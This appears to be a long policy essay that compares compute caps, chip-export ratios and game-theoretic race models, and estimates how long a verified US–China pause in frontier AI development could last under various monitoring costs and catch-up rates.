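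Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion. He listed 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s per developer. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training runs. Barnett also concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

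His figures leave out failed experiments and many later, larger-scale tests. The compute used for new innovations has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 1e24 FLOP, so a strict limit might slow research more in the future than it would have in the past.

The transformer shows how both studies could be right. Its inventors used eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, so neither of Barnett's caps would have stopped them. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and researchers confined to small runs might not have seen how valuable it was. A compute limit may therefore delay the benefits of new ideas more than it prevents the ideas themselves. That delay would be unreliable without restrictions on research as well.

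### Chips bought before and during an agreement

A limit based on existing stocks of chips rewards whoever buys the most before it starts. Barnett's 2026 paper warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some outside the monitoring system. Even a government that hid none would gain by buying before a freeze, because every purchase would raise its permanent allowance.

Buying chips during a halt can also change the balance without affecting any model. Suppose that in the worked example the leader doubles its chips each year and the follower quadruples its own. After two years the leader's best model is still ahead by 20 to 1, but its advantage in chips has fallen from 10 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. If both sides then resumed training, their new models would differ by only 5 to 1. Even if both sides' stocks grew at the same rate, the extra compute would let a country that broke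 the agreement reach the leader's frozen level sooner, as Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

A leader that wanted to keep its lead through a halt would therefore need a limit on chips as well. The follower would have reason to resist that limit, because buying or making more chips is one of the few ways it could improve its position while training was suspended.

### Proposals for a fixed ratio

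American politicians have proposed something close to the fixed ratio that, judging by the example, a leader would want. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department about AI chip exports. He suggested holding China's total compute, from both Chinese production and imports, to no more than 10 percent of America's (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The committee announced the proposal in *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) and gave its aim as "enduring" American dominance in AI.

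This was a plan for export controls, and China would have had no say in it. If Chinese factories alone took the country above 10 percent, stopping exports would not restore the ratio, and the United States would have to add chips of its own. The plan set no limit on American compute, so if the United States added ten million chips, China could add a million of equal power, and both could go on training larger models.

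AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) recommends a US-to-China ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below its estimate of the current ratio. This would allow some American sales without greatly strengthening China. The US government adopted a looser limit in January 2026, capping shipments of each permitted chip to China at half the number already bought for use in the United States, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). CNAS calculated that China could buy up to 850,000 Nvidia H200s under the rule, while AI Frontiers thought it might allow as many as two million. If Washington extended the rule to every new chip and China bought its full share, the ratio of the two countries' new purchases would approach 2 to 1.

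The effect of any fixed ratio depends on how officials count. AI Frontiers puts the American advantage between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and 80,000 Hours puts it at about 16 to 1. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, or about 3 to 1 before adjusting for the greater power of American chips. If the cut-off were 10 to 1, officials using the 80,000 Hours estimate would allow more exports, while officials using the unadjusted count would forbid them. Outsiders can't easily settle which ratio is right, because even estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips.

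CSIS also objects to relying on national totals, because the main issue is whether China can bring enough compute together in one place. If the leader has ten times as many chips but divides them equally among five companies, while the follower gives all of its chips to one, the leader's largest possible run is only twice the size of the follower's.

A constant compute ratio may also give the leader less of an advantage over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares the largest developers with one on a small, fixed budget. In its model, the large developers' advantage eventually shrinks even though their budgets keep growing, because each increase in compute helps less and everyone benefits from better chips and algorithms. But the model measures advantage by how accurately AI systems predict text, and a small difference in accuracy might still matter a lot in practice.

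By April 2026 Moolenaar had moved away from the ratio. The *SCALE Act* (2026), a bill he introduced in the House, would set a yearly standard allowing the sale of chips up to 10 percent better than the best China could make in quantity. Officials would find this easier to measure than China's total compute, but it would not hold the overall ratio at any particular level.

### When the aim is safety

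A government that mainly feared a catastrophe might reject all of these calculations about position, because it would care whether anyone could train a dangerous model. An equal 10 percent cut would fully preserve the leader's advantage but do almost nothing for safety, and a fixed ratio would let both sides keep growing. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of the American lead because they consider the race itself more dangerous.

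But a lead can still matter to people concerned about safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to extend its lead so that it has more time to manage the risks of AI systems that do AI research. It also wants to avoid rules that put cautious countries at a disadvantage. IFP points out that "pacing" could mean many policies. Its own version would move chips and researchers from the riskiest work to safety research or to wider use of existing models. This need not change the ratio of chips between countries.

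This makes it hard to infer motives from a proposal alone. A leader that proposes a halt might want to prevent a catastrophe or to stay ahead. Accepting a fixed ceiling that eventually erases most of its lead would be stronger evidence that it cares about safety. A ceiling of 1e26 FLOP would require no immediate sacrifice from the follower in the example, but a ceiling of 1e25 would force it to cut its largest runs by 90 percent.

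## Does a closer race make each side less careful?

The limits compared so far all require both sides to agree. Without an agreement, each side decides alone how much speed to give up for safety. Most mathematical models of these races predict less caution when the rivals are close, but the prediction can reverse if the side that is behind is desperate and still has a fair chance of winning.

### A race with one winner

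*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

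A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore depends on fear of disaster as well as dislike of the rival. A government that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad for it as losing the race has an enmity of only 0.1, however hostile it feels.

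Suppose that two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.6, and that both know these numbers. If the leader took full precautions, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. That would give it a payoff of almost 0.7, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win, so it would cut corners. The leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must go below s − 0.3, so the leader is secure when:

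s − 0.3 ≤ 0.4 × s, which means s ≤ 0.5

The leader wins, but with a 50 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, capped at 1. The table applies this rule to other cases.

| Capability gap | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
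| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

In this model, a closer race makes the leader less careful unless the gap is wide enough for complete safety. The follower never overtakes the leader, and it affects the outcome only because the leader has to guard against being overtaken.

### Does it help to know how strong the rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams that know every team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know none, not even their own. They assumed that each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is high, capability matters more than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. The next table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas.

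| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and the maximum capability is high. With a maximum of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble.

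Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a disaster is likely only if a weak team wins, which requires every team to be weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races, which can also happen between strong teams. Knowing everyone's capability is therefore worse than knowing only one's own in the first and third rows, but better in the last.

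Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this result depends heavily on luck. In their model the higher score doesn't always win. If one state's score is d points higher, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 65 percent chance of winning when m is 2 and a 95 percent chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

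When luck matters more, states gain less by cutting corners and generally take fewer risks. For two equally capable states that know each other's capability, the equations give a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when m is 10, 17 percent when m is 4, and zero when m is about 3.3 or less. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is certain in all three cases. When m is 10, a close race is still more dangerous, since a capability gap of 0.3 would lower the risk to about 51 percent, but the difference is much smaller than before.

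Luck also affects whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer or more dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, because a state that can see it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. They think decisiveness is usually low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher near the end.

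They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States began spending heavily on a bomb. It tested one in July 1945, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of losing the race to Germany can't fully explain why the United States took that risk.

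The missile gap, when many Americans wrongly believed they were behind, fits the theory better. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about the small Soviet arsenal might have prevented the American build-up. However, building more missiles differs from taking fewer precautions with them. These are also a few chosen cases, which can illustrate the model but not test it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a better reason for openness. It models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so both find it harder to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues' model is a weak argument against inspections because its teams choose their safety levels once and never get to respond, while the purpose of inspections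 is to let each side respond to what the other does.

### When the follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology in stages. In each round a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Waiting gives both states a chance to reach the final stage, where the technology is completely safe. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

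In a simplified, one-round version, suppose the follower is certain to lose if it waits, while deploying its technology now would give it a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.9, waiting is worth −0.9 and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.73, so the follower deploys. With an enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and deploying is worth −0.31, so it waits. A follower with an enmity of 0.9 would also wait if its chance of winning were only 1 percent.

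Stafford and colleagues' full model follows the same pattern. When enmity is moderate or the follower is very weak, the follower holds back, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. When enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, the follower gambles while it is behind. Catching up then makes it more careful, because it can achieve the same performance with a technology it understands better. In one of their examples, better understanding cuts the risk of disaster per deployment from 11 percent to 1 percent. The leader may become reckless too, because winning quickly would stop the follower from causing a disaster.

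This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result because a follower with a lower score can still win, and can cause a disaster whether or not it would have won. Waiting is also worth more to tied rivals when a safe version is on the way. But none of the three models shows a lower risk when rivals are more hostile.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster is below about 17 percent per attempt. Between 17 and 20 percent, the follower holds back. Above 20 percent, the leader waits as well, and the two deploy only a weaker version if they draw level. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would then deploy their most powerful version. Once both are doing so, further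 reductions in the risk per attempt lower the overall chance of disaster.

### Slowing down alone

In these models, a compute limit that one side adopts alone is a kind of precaution, since it reduces that side's performance whether or not the rival does the same. A leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take precautions equal to its lead divided by enmity. In the first example, the leader was able to give up 0.5 points with a lead of only 0.3 because the follower also feared a disaster and gave up 0.2 points.

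Dario Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead matches the case in which enmity is 1 and the follower takes no precautions. If Chinese leaders feared a catastrophe much more than an American victory, the United States could slow down by more than its lead. The rule would allow too much slowing if a determined follower could still win by luck.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a choice between pausing and racing, which is closer to adopting or rejecting a strict limit. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the two countries are close, both usually race unless they consider a catastrophe very costly. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause while the follower continues, because the leader is likely to win anyway and the follower sees a small chance of overtaking. Two of the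 seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. However, the result about one-sided pauses does little to support that campaign, because it shows that the follower may keep racing even if the leader pauses.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a race without a finish line. The companies in their model earn profits continuously, and the danger depends on how far the best system is ahead of safety research. The leader may race until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. This restraint is temporary because the follower keeps racing.

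Their equations also show when two equal companies would both gain from slowing down. Suppose that racing would raise each company's profits by 10 percent a year, but safety research can keep up with only 60 percent of that speed. Slowing to the speed of safety research would reduce profit growth by 4 percentage points, to 6 percent a year. If racing brought a constant risk of disaster above 4 percent a year, both companies would be better off slowing down. They might still race, because at intermediate levels of risk they can settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects the other to do, and racing stops being stable only when the risk is high.

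In some models, a country never has a reason to hold back alone. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Falling behind by one point reduces its security by the same amount whether it started far ahead or level, so a large lead doesn't make restraint any safer. The formula also omits the harm a catastrophe would cause, and avoiding that harm is the main reason a country might want to slow down.

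A leader that slows down alone could also turn a harmless follower into a reckless one. A country with no chance of winning has little reason to take risks. If the leader limits its own training, the follower gets closer and may start to cut corners on safety before it catches up. Stafford and colleagues warn of this transition, which is most dangerous when losing looks almost as bad as a catastrophe. So whether the United States could slow down safely would depend partly on how Chinese leaders judge their chances of winning.

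None of these models measures a lead in months or FLOP, so they can't be used to judge whether seven months is large or small. If the much larger American lead in chips decides the race, Washington has more room to slow down than the gap between AI models suggests.

### One prize, two players and a shared disaster

Many of the results depend on there being a single prize. Arbel and Tokson question whether AI has a finish line. If they are right to doubt it, enmity would be lower, because each side would lose less by coming second. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same point about fighter jets, arguing that even bitter rivals are unlikely to take extreme risks for an aircraft that is only slightly better. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies still race when the risk of disaster is low, even though they never reach a finish line.

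The assumption of one decision-maker per country is harder to defend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its two-player model leaves out private companies and smaller states. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, how careful teams are depends on the gap between the best two, and a leading American company's closest rival is often another American company. These companies could therefore be careless even if China were years behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them toward speed. A national limit that covered every American developer would ease this domestic pressure, but not competition from China.

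Release schedules provide some evidence of that pressure. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reports that companies once sometimes held models back for many months before release. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He attributes the change partly to better testing procedures and partly to competition. His examples don't show whether companies become less careful as a particular rival gets closer, as the race models predict.

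The models also differ on who causes and suffers a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides affect the risk, because a losing country could also release a dangerous system. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, states that share responsibility equally choose 55 percent as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions, while its rival gets some of the benefit.

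At the other extreme, the harm might fall only on whoever takes the risk. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe choices can set back the winner but don't hurt anyone else. Stafford and colleagues tried a version of their model with private harm and found the same general pattern of reckless followers. But the follower's mistakes no longer harm the leader, so the leader has one less reason to rush.

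### Caution without inspectors

These models predict how careful each side will be when it acts alone, not whether it would accept inspectors. But Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs at least show how much an agreement could be worth. In the table, enmity is 0.6 and both sides promise complete safety.

| Capability gap | Payoffs without agreement (leader, follower) | Payoffs if both keep the promise | Follower's payoff if it cheats |
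|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.7 each, on average | Almost 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1 and 0.4 | Almost 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1 and 0.4 | 1 and 0.4 | Almost 0.4 |

An agreement helps both sides most when they are level, but both are also tempted to cheat then, so each would want a way to check on the other. A leader that is 0.6 ahead already takes full precautions and gains nothing from a promise. It might still refuse inspections, especially if inspectors could learn its secrets.

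A reckless follower, on the other hand, might accept a limit if it got something in return. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The race models leave out such bargains and the cost of checking that both sides keep them. In Gan's model of a verified pause, by contrast, each country decides whether to join and pays for monitoring.

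## How long could a verified pause last between unequal rivals?

In the main example in Gan's November 2026 working paper, a verified pause between a leader and a follower can last almost 19 months. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would exceed each country's gain from the pause. Under other assumptions, the pause can last almost 32 months or no agreement is possible from the start, so the 19-month figure is less useful than the reasoning behind it.

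The pause in the model begins when AI can do all the programming at the leading companies. At full speed, the leader would then need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. Gan took these milestones and several other inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its members' median estimates of when the first milestone will be reached range from 2027 to 2030.

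### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead

The follower in Gan's model makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount each month, a, and diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, δ. The follower's speed is therefore:

a + δ × gap

When the leader halts, the follower slows down as the gap shrinks, because it has less left to copy. Suppose that before the halt both countries advance by one unit a month and the follower is six units behind, so the raw lead is six months. Of the follower's monthly progress, 0.8 units come from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. At a constant speed, it would catch up six months after the leader halted. But with less to copy, it is still 1.9 units behind after six months and its speed has fallen to 0.45 units a month, so it needs another six months to catch up.

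The general formula is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. In the example, u is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and δ is 0.8 / 6 = 0.133, so the catch-up time is 1.61 / 0.133, or about 12 months, twice the raw lead.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States has a raw lead of four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. From these figures, Gan infers how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If catching up takes 12 months, the share is 94 percent with a raw lead of four months, 80 percent with six and 58 percent with eight. In the main example, Gan assumes a six-month lead, growing compute and AI that speeds up research, which gives a share of 81 percent.

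Nobody has measured that share directly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow American work through distillation, borrowed techniques, cheaper access to the same training material or espionage. If a Chinese industry that had never copied anything would need 13 or 14 months to reach today's American level, the real one would plausibly need about a year. But different mixes of copying and research could produce the same catch-up time, and the mix has a large effect on how long a pause can last.

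### What could the leader do alone?

In Gan's main example, a leader that paused alone would lose its lead after 12 months. It could slow down for much longer and stay ahead, because diffusion stops once the two countries are equally capable, and the follower can then overtake only through its own research. At that point, the follower's research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader could cut the share of its compute used for capability research from half to a little under 1 percent without being overtaken.

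The leader could not make the world safe just by staying ahead, because the follower would keep developing AI. The table gives Gan's estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe when only the leader changes its behaviour.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% |
| Pause for 12 months and continue safety research | 29% |
| Spend 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% |
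| Let only older models help with AI research | 87% |
| Slow down whenever the monthly risk would exceed a ceiling | 97% |

The AI Futures Project proposed versions of all these restraints for the United States, and considers a risk ceiling the best of them if regulators can run it well. A ceiling slows development most when AI systems are most capable, which is when extra time for safety work is most useful. In Gan's model, the same timing makes the ceiling fail, because the follower catches up while both countries have very capable systems. The chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13 to 47 percent. However, the AI Futures Project would relax the ceiling if China accelerated, while Gan's simulation has a fixed ceiling and a follower that never changes its plans.

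An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A 12-month joint pause leaves a risk of 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent the leader can achieve alone. The risk falls to 7 percent with a 24-month joint pause and to 2.3 percent with a 36-month one. These estimates assume that the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other, for instance by building defences against its AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk, because the follower still develops equally dangerous systems with less safety research behind them.

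### When would cheating pay?

In a breakout, a country that has agreed to pause secretly carries on while its rival waits. To find out when this would be worthwhile, Gan gives each outcome a payoff. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over the strategic benefits of AI is worth another 4, which the two countries expect to share equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do.

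| Outcome for a country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out while its rival waits | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. So both race and get 1.0 each.

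Monitoring can change this if it reveals a breakout early enough. The time in which a country can still respond before the breakout succeeds is the response window, w. When the follower cheats, Gan sets the window equal to the follower's catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. Inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance that they do so within the window is:

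1 − e^(−m × w)

If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6. The cheating country then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay as long as its average payoff is no higher than that of a joint pause:

3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)) ≤ 2.5

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

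m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.0319. At that rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to discover a breakout and would have a 32 percent chance of discovering it in time. This is enough to deter a country that decides by average payoffs, because it has much more to lose from being discovered than to gain from success.

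Monitoring at intensity m costs each country 27 × m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will agree to an intensity above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. The least that deters and the most that both will pay for are equal when:

0.383 / w = 0.0556, which gives w = 6.89 months

If the window is longer than 6.89 months, some level of monitoring is both sufficient for deterrence and affordable. If it is shorter, the countries could still deter each other, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring required.

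This is a low standard of deterrence. A country that ignored the odds and cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time at the minimum level of monitoring, and 51 percent of the time at the start of the pause even at the highest level both countries would accept. A government that insisted on a 90 percent chance of discovery would need a monitoring intensity of 0.19, which would reduce its payoff by 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. The model therefore suits governments that trust each other to act on incentives, but few defence ministries are likely to accept a two-in-three chance of being overtaken if a rival cheats.

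### Why the window shrinks

During Gan's pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and their total compute doubles every six months. Tests of their best models would show the same gap throughout. But a follower that began to cheat a year into the pause would have four times as much compute as at the start, so it would catch up sooner than if it had cheated from the beginning.

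| Months into the pause | Response window | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window for detecting a breakout shrinks to 6.89 months by month 18.9. From then on, paying for enough monitoring would leave both countries with a payoff below the 1.0 they get from racing. An inspection system that needs ten months to detect a breakout would be fast enough at the beginning but too slow a year later, even if both countries had complied perfectly. Negotiators would therefore have to write a standard that gets stricter over time or plan to end the pause earlier.

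The last date is sensitive to how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months, it would be month 10.9. The date also depends on the cost of monitoring and on how quickly the leader can restart, as the next table shows for a planned pause of 36 months.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay in restarting | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the main example's | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
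| As in the main example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | No agreement | No agreement | No agreement |

After month 31.8, the pause would end as planned before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies. A leader that reassigned its researchers or converted its data centres to other work would make its pause more convincing, but would also take longer to respond if the follower cheated.

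The AI Futures Project also worries that compute nobody may use for training would pile up during an international pause and could drive very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. Its Plan A would address this by letting each side destroy the other's compute. The group thinks international agreements with such safeguards could provide years and perhaps decades of additional time.

Another solution is to stop compute from growing. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze on chips would keep it open. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion article based on a longer report, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday propose that factories stop making chips suitable for training. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models, some with the model built into the circuits, and governments would gradually retire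 the older chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Gan's calculation leaves out efficiency gains from research during the pause, which would shorten the window even if nobody bought another chip.

An online essay from September 2026, *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, proposes adjusting the limit itself. The old nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The essay would keep everyone an estimated two to three years away from dangerous AI, to be reasonably sure the true figure is at least one year. If a more efficient training method leaked, the authority in charge could order the strongest permitted models deleted or reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. The essay's figure is the time needed to reach a dangerous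 capability, while Gan's is the time needed to overtake a rival, so the two are not directly comparable.

The essay's proposal would also weaken the leader's position. Its author thinks AI may be only one or two years from improving itself without human help, and would therefore delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. All three are American. Deleting them while leaving the best open-weight models in place would lengthen everyone's breakout time, but it would also remove much of the American lead in models on the first day.

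### Rivals that are more alike

In Gan's main example, the follower has far less compute than the leader and depends heavily on copying. The next table keeps the follower six months behind but strengthens its own research and reduces diffusion, so that it still keeps pace with the leader when the pause begins. The exception is the last row, where the follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it.

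| Follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last date for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months | No agreement |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months | No agreement |

As the gap closes, a follower finds it harder to copy the leader but no harder to do its own research. A follower with as much compute as the leader therefore catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, so they could at least begin a pause.

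The table also suggests that Gan's main example may overstate how long a pause between the United States and China could last. The follower in that example does as much research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. If the American advantage in computing power is 16 to 1, as 80,000 Hours estimated, China has about 6 percent as much compute as the United States. By Gan's square-root rule, China would then do research at a quarter of the American speed, close to the 27 percent listed for one follower in the table, and a pause would last about eight months. This comparison is rough because national totals don't show how much compute each country's companies use for research.

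A lead in compute can partly make up for a smaller lead in models. If the follower copies nothing, a pause can begin only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind with equal compute, 7.3 months behind with half the leader's compute, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter. So a leader whose models were five months ahead could still have time to respond if it kept four times the follower's compute.

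When countries are level in both models and compute, a secret advance of any size puts one of them ahead. If any lead were decisive, no monitoring would be fast enough, so they can agree to a pause only if a breakout has to open up a long lead before it matters. With a decisive lead of six months, they could not agree at all. With nine months they could pause until month 5.7, with 12 months until month 12.4, and with 18 months until month 22.8. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, level rivals had the most to gain from a promise of safety, but Gan's results suggest that they would also have the most trouble enforcing one.

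A joint pause ends sooner when the leader is expected to win a larger share of the control over AI. Suppose both countries expect the leader to win 55 percent in an open race and to keep the same share in a pause. The follower's payoff from pausing falls from 2.5 to 2.32, and its payoff from racing falls from 1.0 to 0.88. A successful breakout would still give it full control, worth 3.2. The follower is therefore more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring, so the necessary window rises to 8.94 months and the pause ends at month 10.8. If the leader's share is 60 percent, the pause ends at month 2.9. If it is 45 percent, the pause could last until month 25.7.

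A bigger lead in capability could therefore help or harm an agreement. It gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout, but the follower may also conclude that an honest pause would lock in a poor share. Gan treats the two effects separately and doesn't estimate which is stronger.

The leader might cheat as well. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, although the leader's compute is growing too. If a secret American advance became decisive after making 12 months' worth of normal progress, the follower's window would shrink faster than the leader's, and the pause would end at month 12.4. If the advance became decisive only once the leader had completed its development, the pause would still end at month 18.9. A Chinese government worried about American cheating would therefore have reason to want a shorter pause, or more monitoring of American companies,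 than the main example implies.

### Buying more time

Cheaper monitoring and a faster restart both lengthen the pause, but countries can also make the pause more valuable. In Gan's main example, the follower makes progress on AI safety at half the leader's rate. An agreement could require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In that example, this would lower the risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

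Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk, reducing it to 6.8 percent. This raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has slightly less reason to cheat and can spend slightly more on monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the pause can last until month 25.5. The benefit would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

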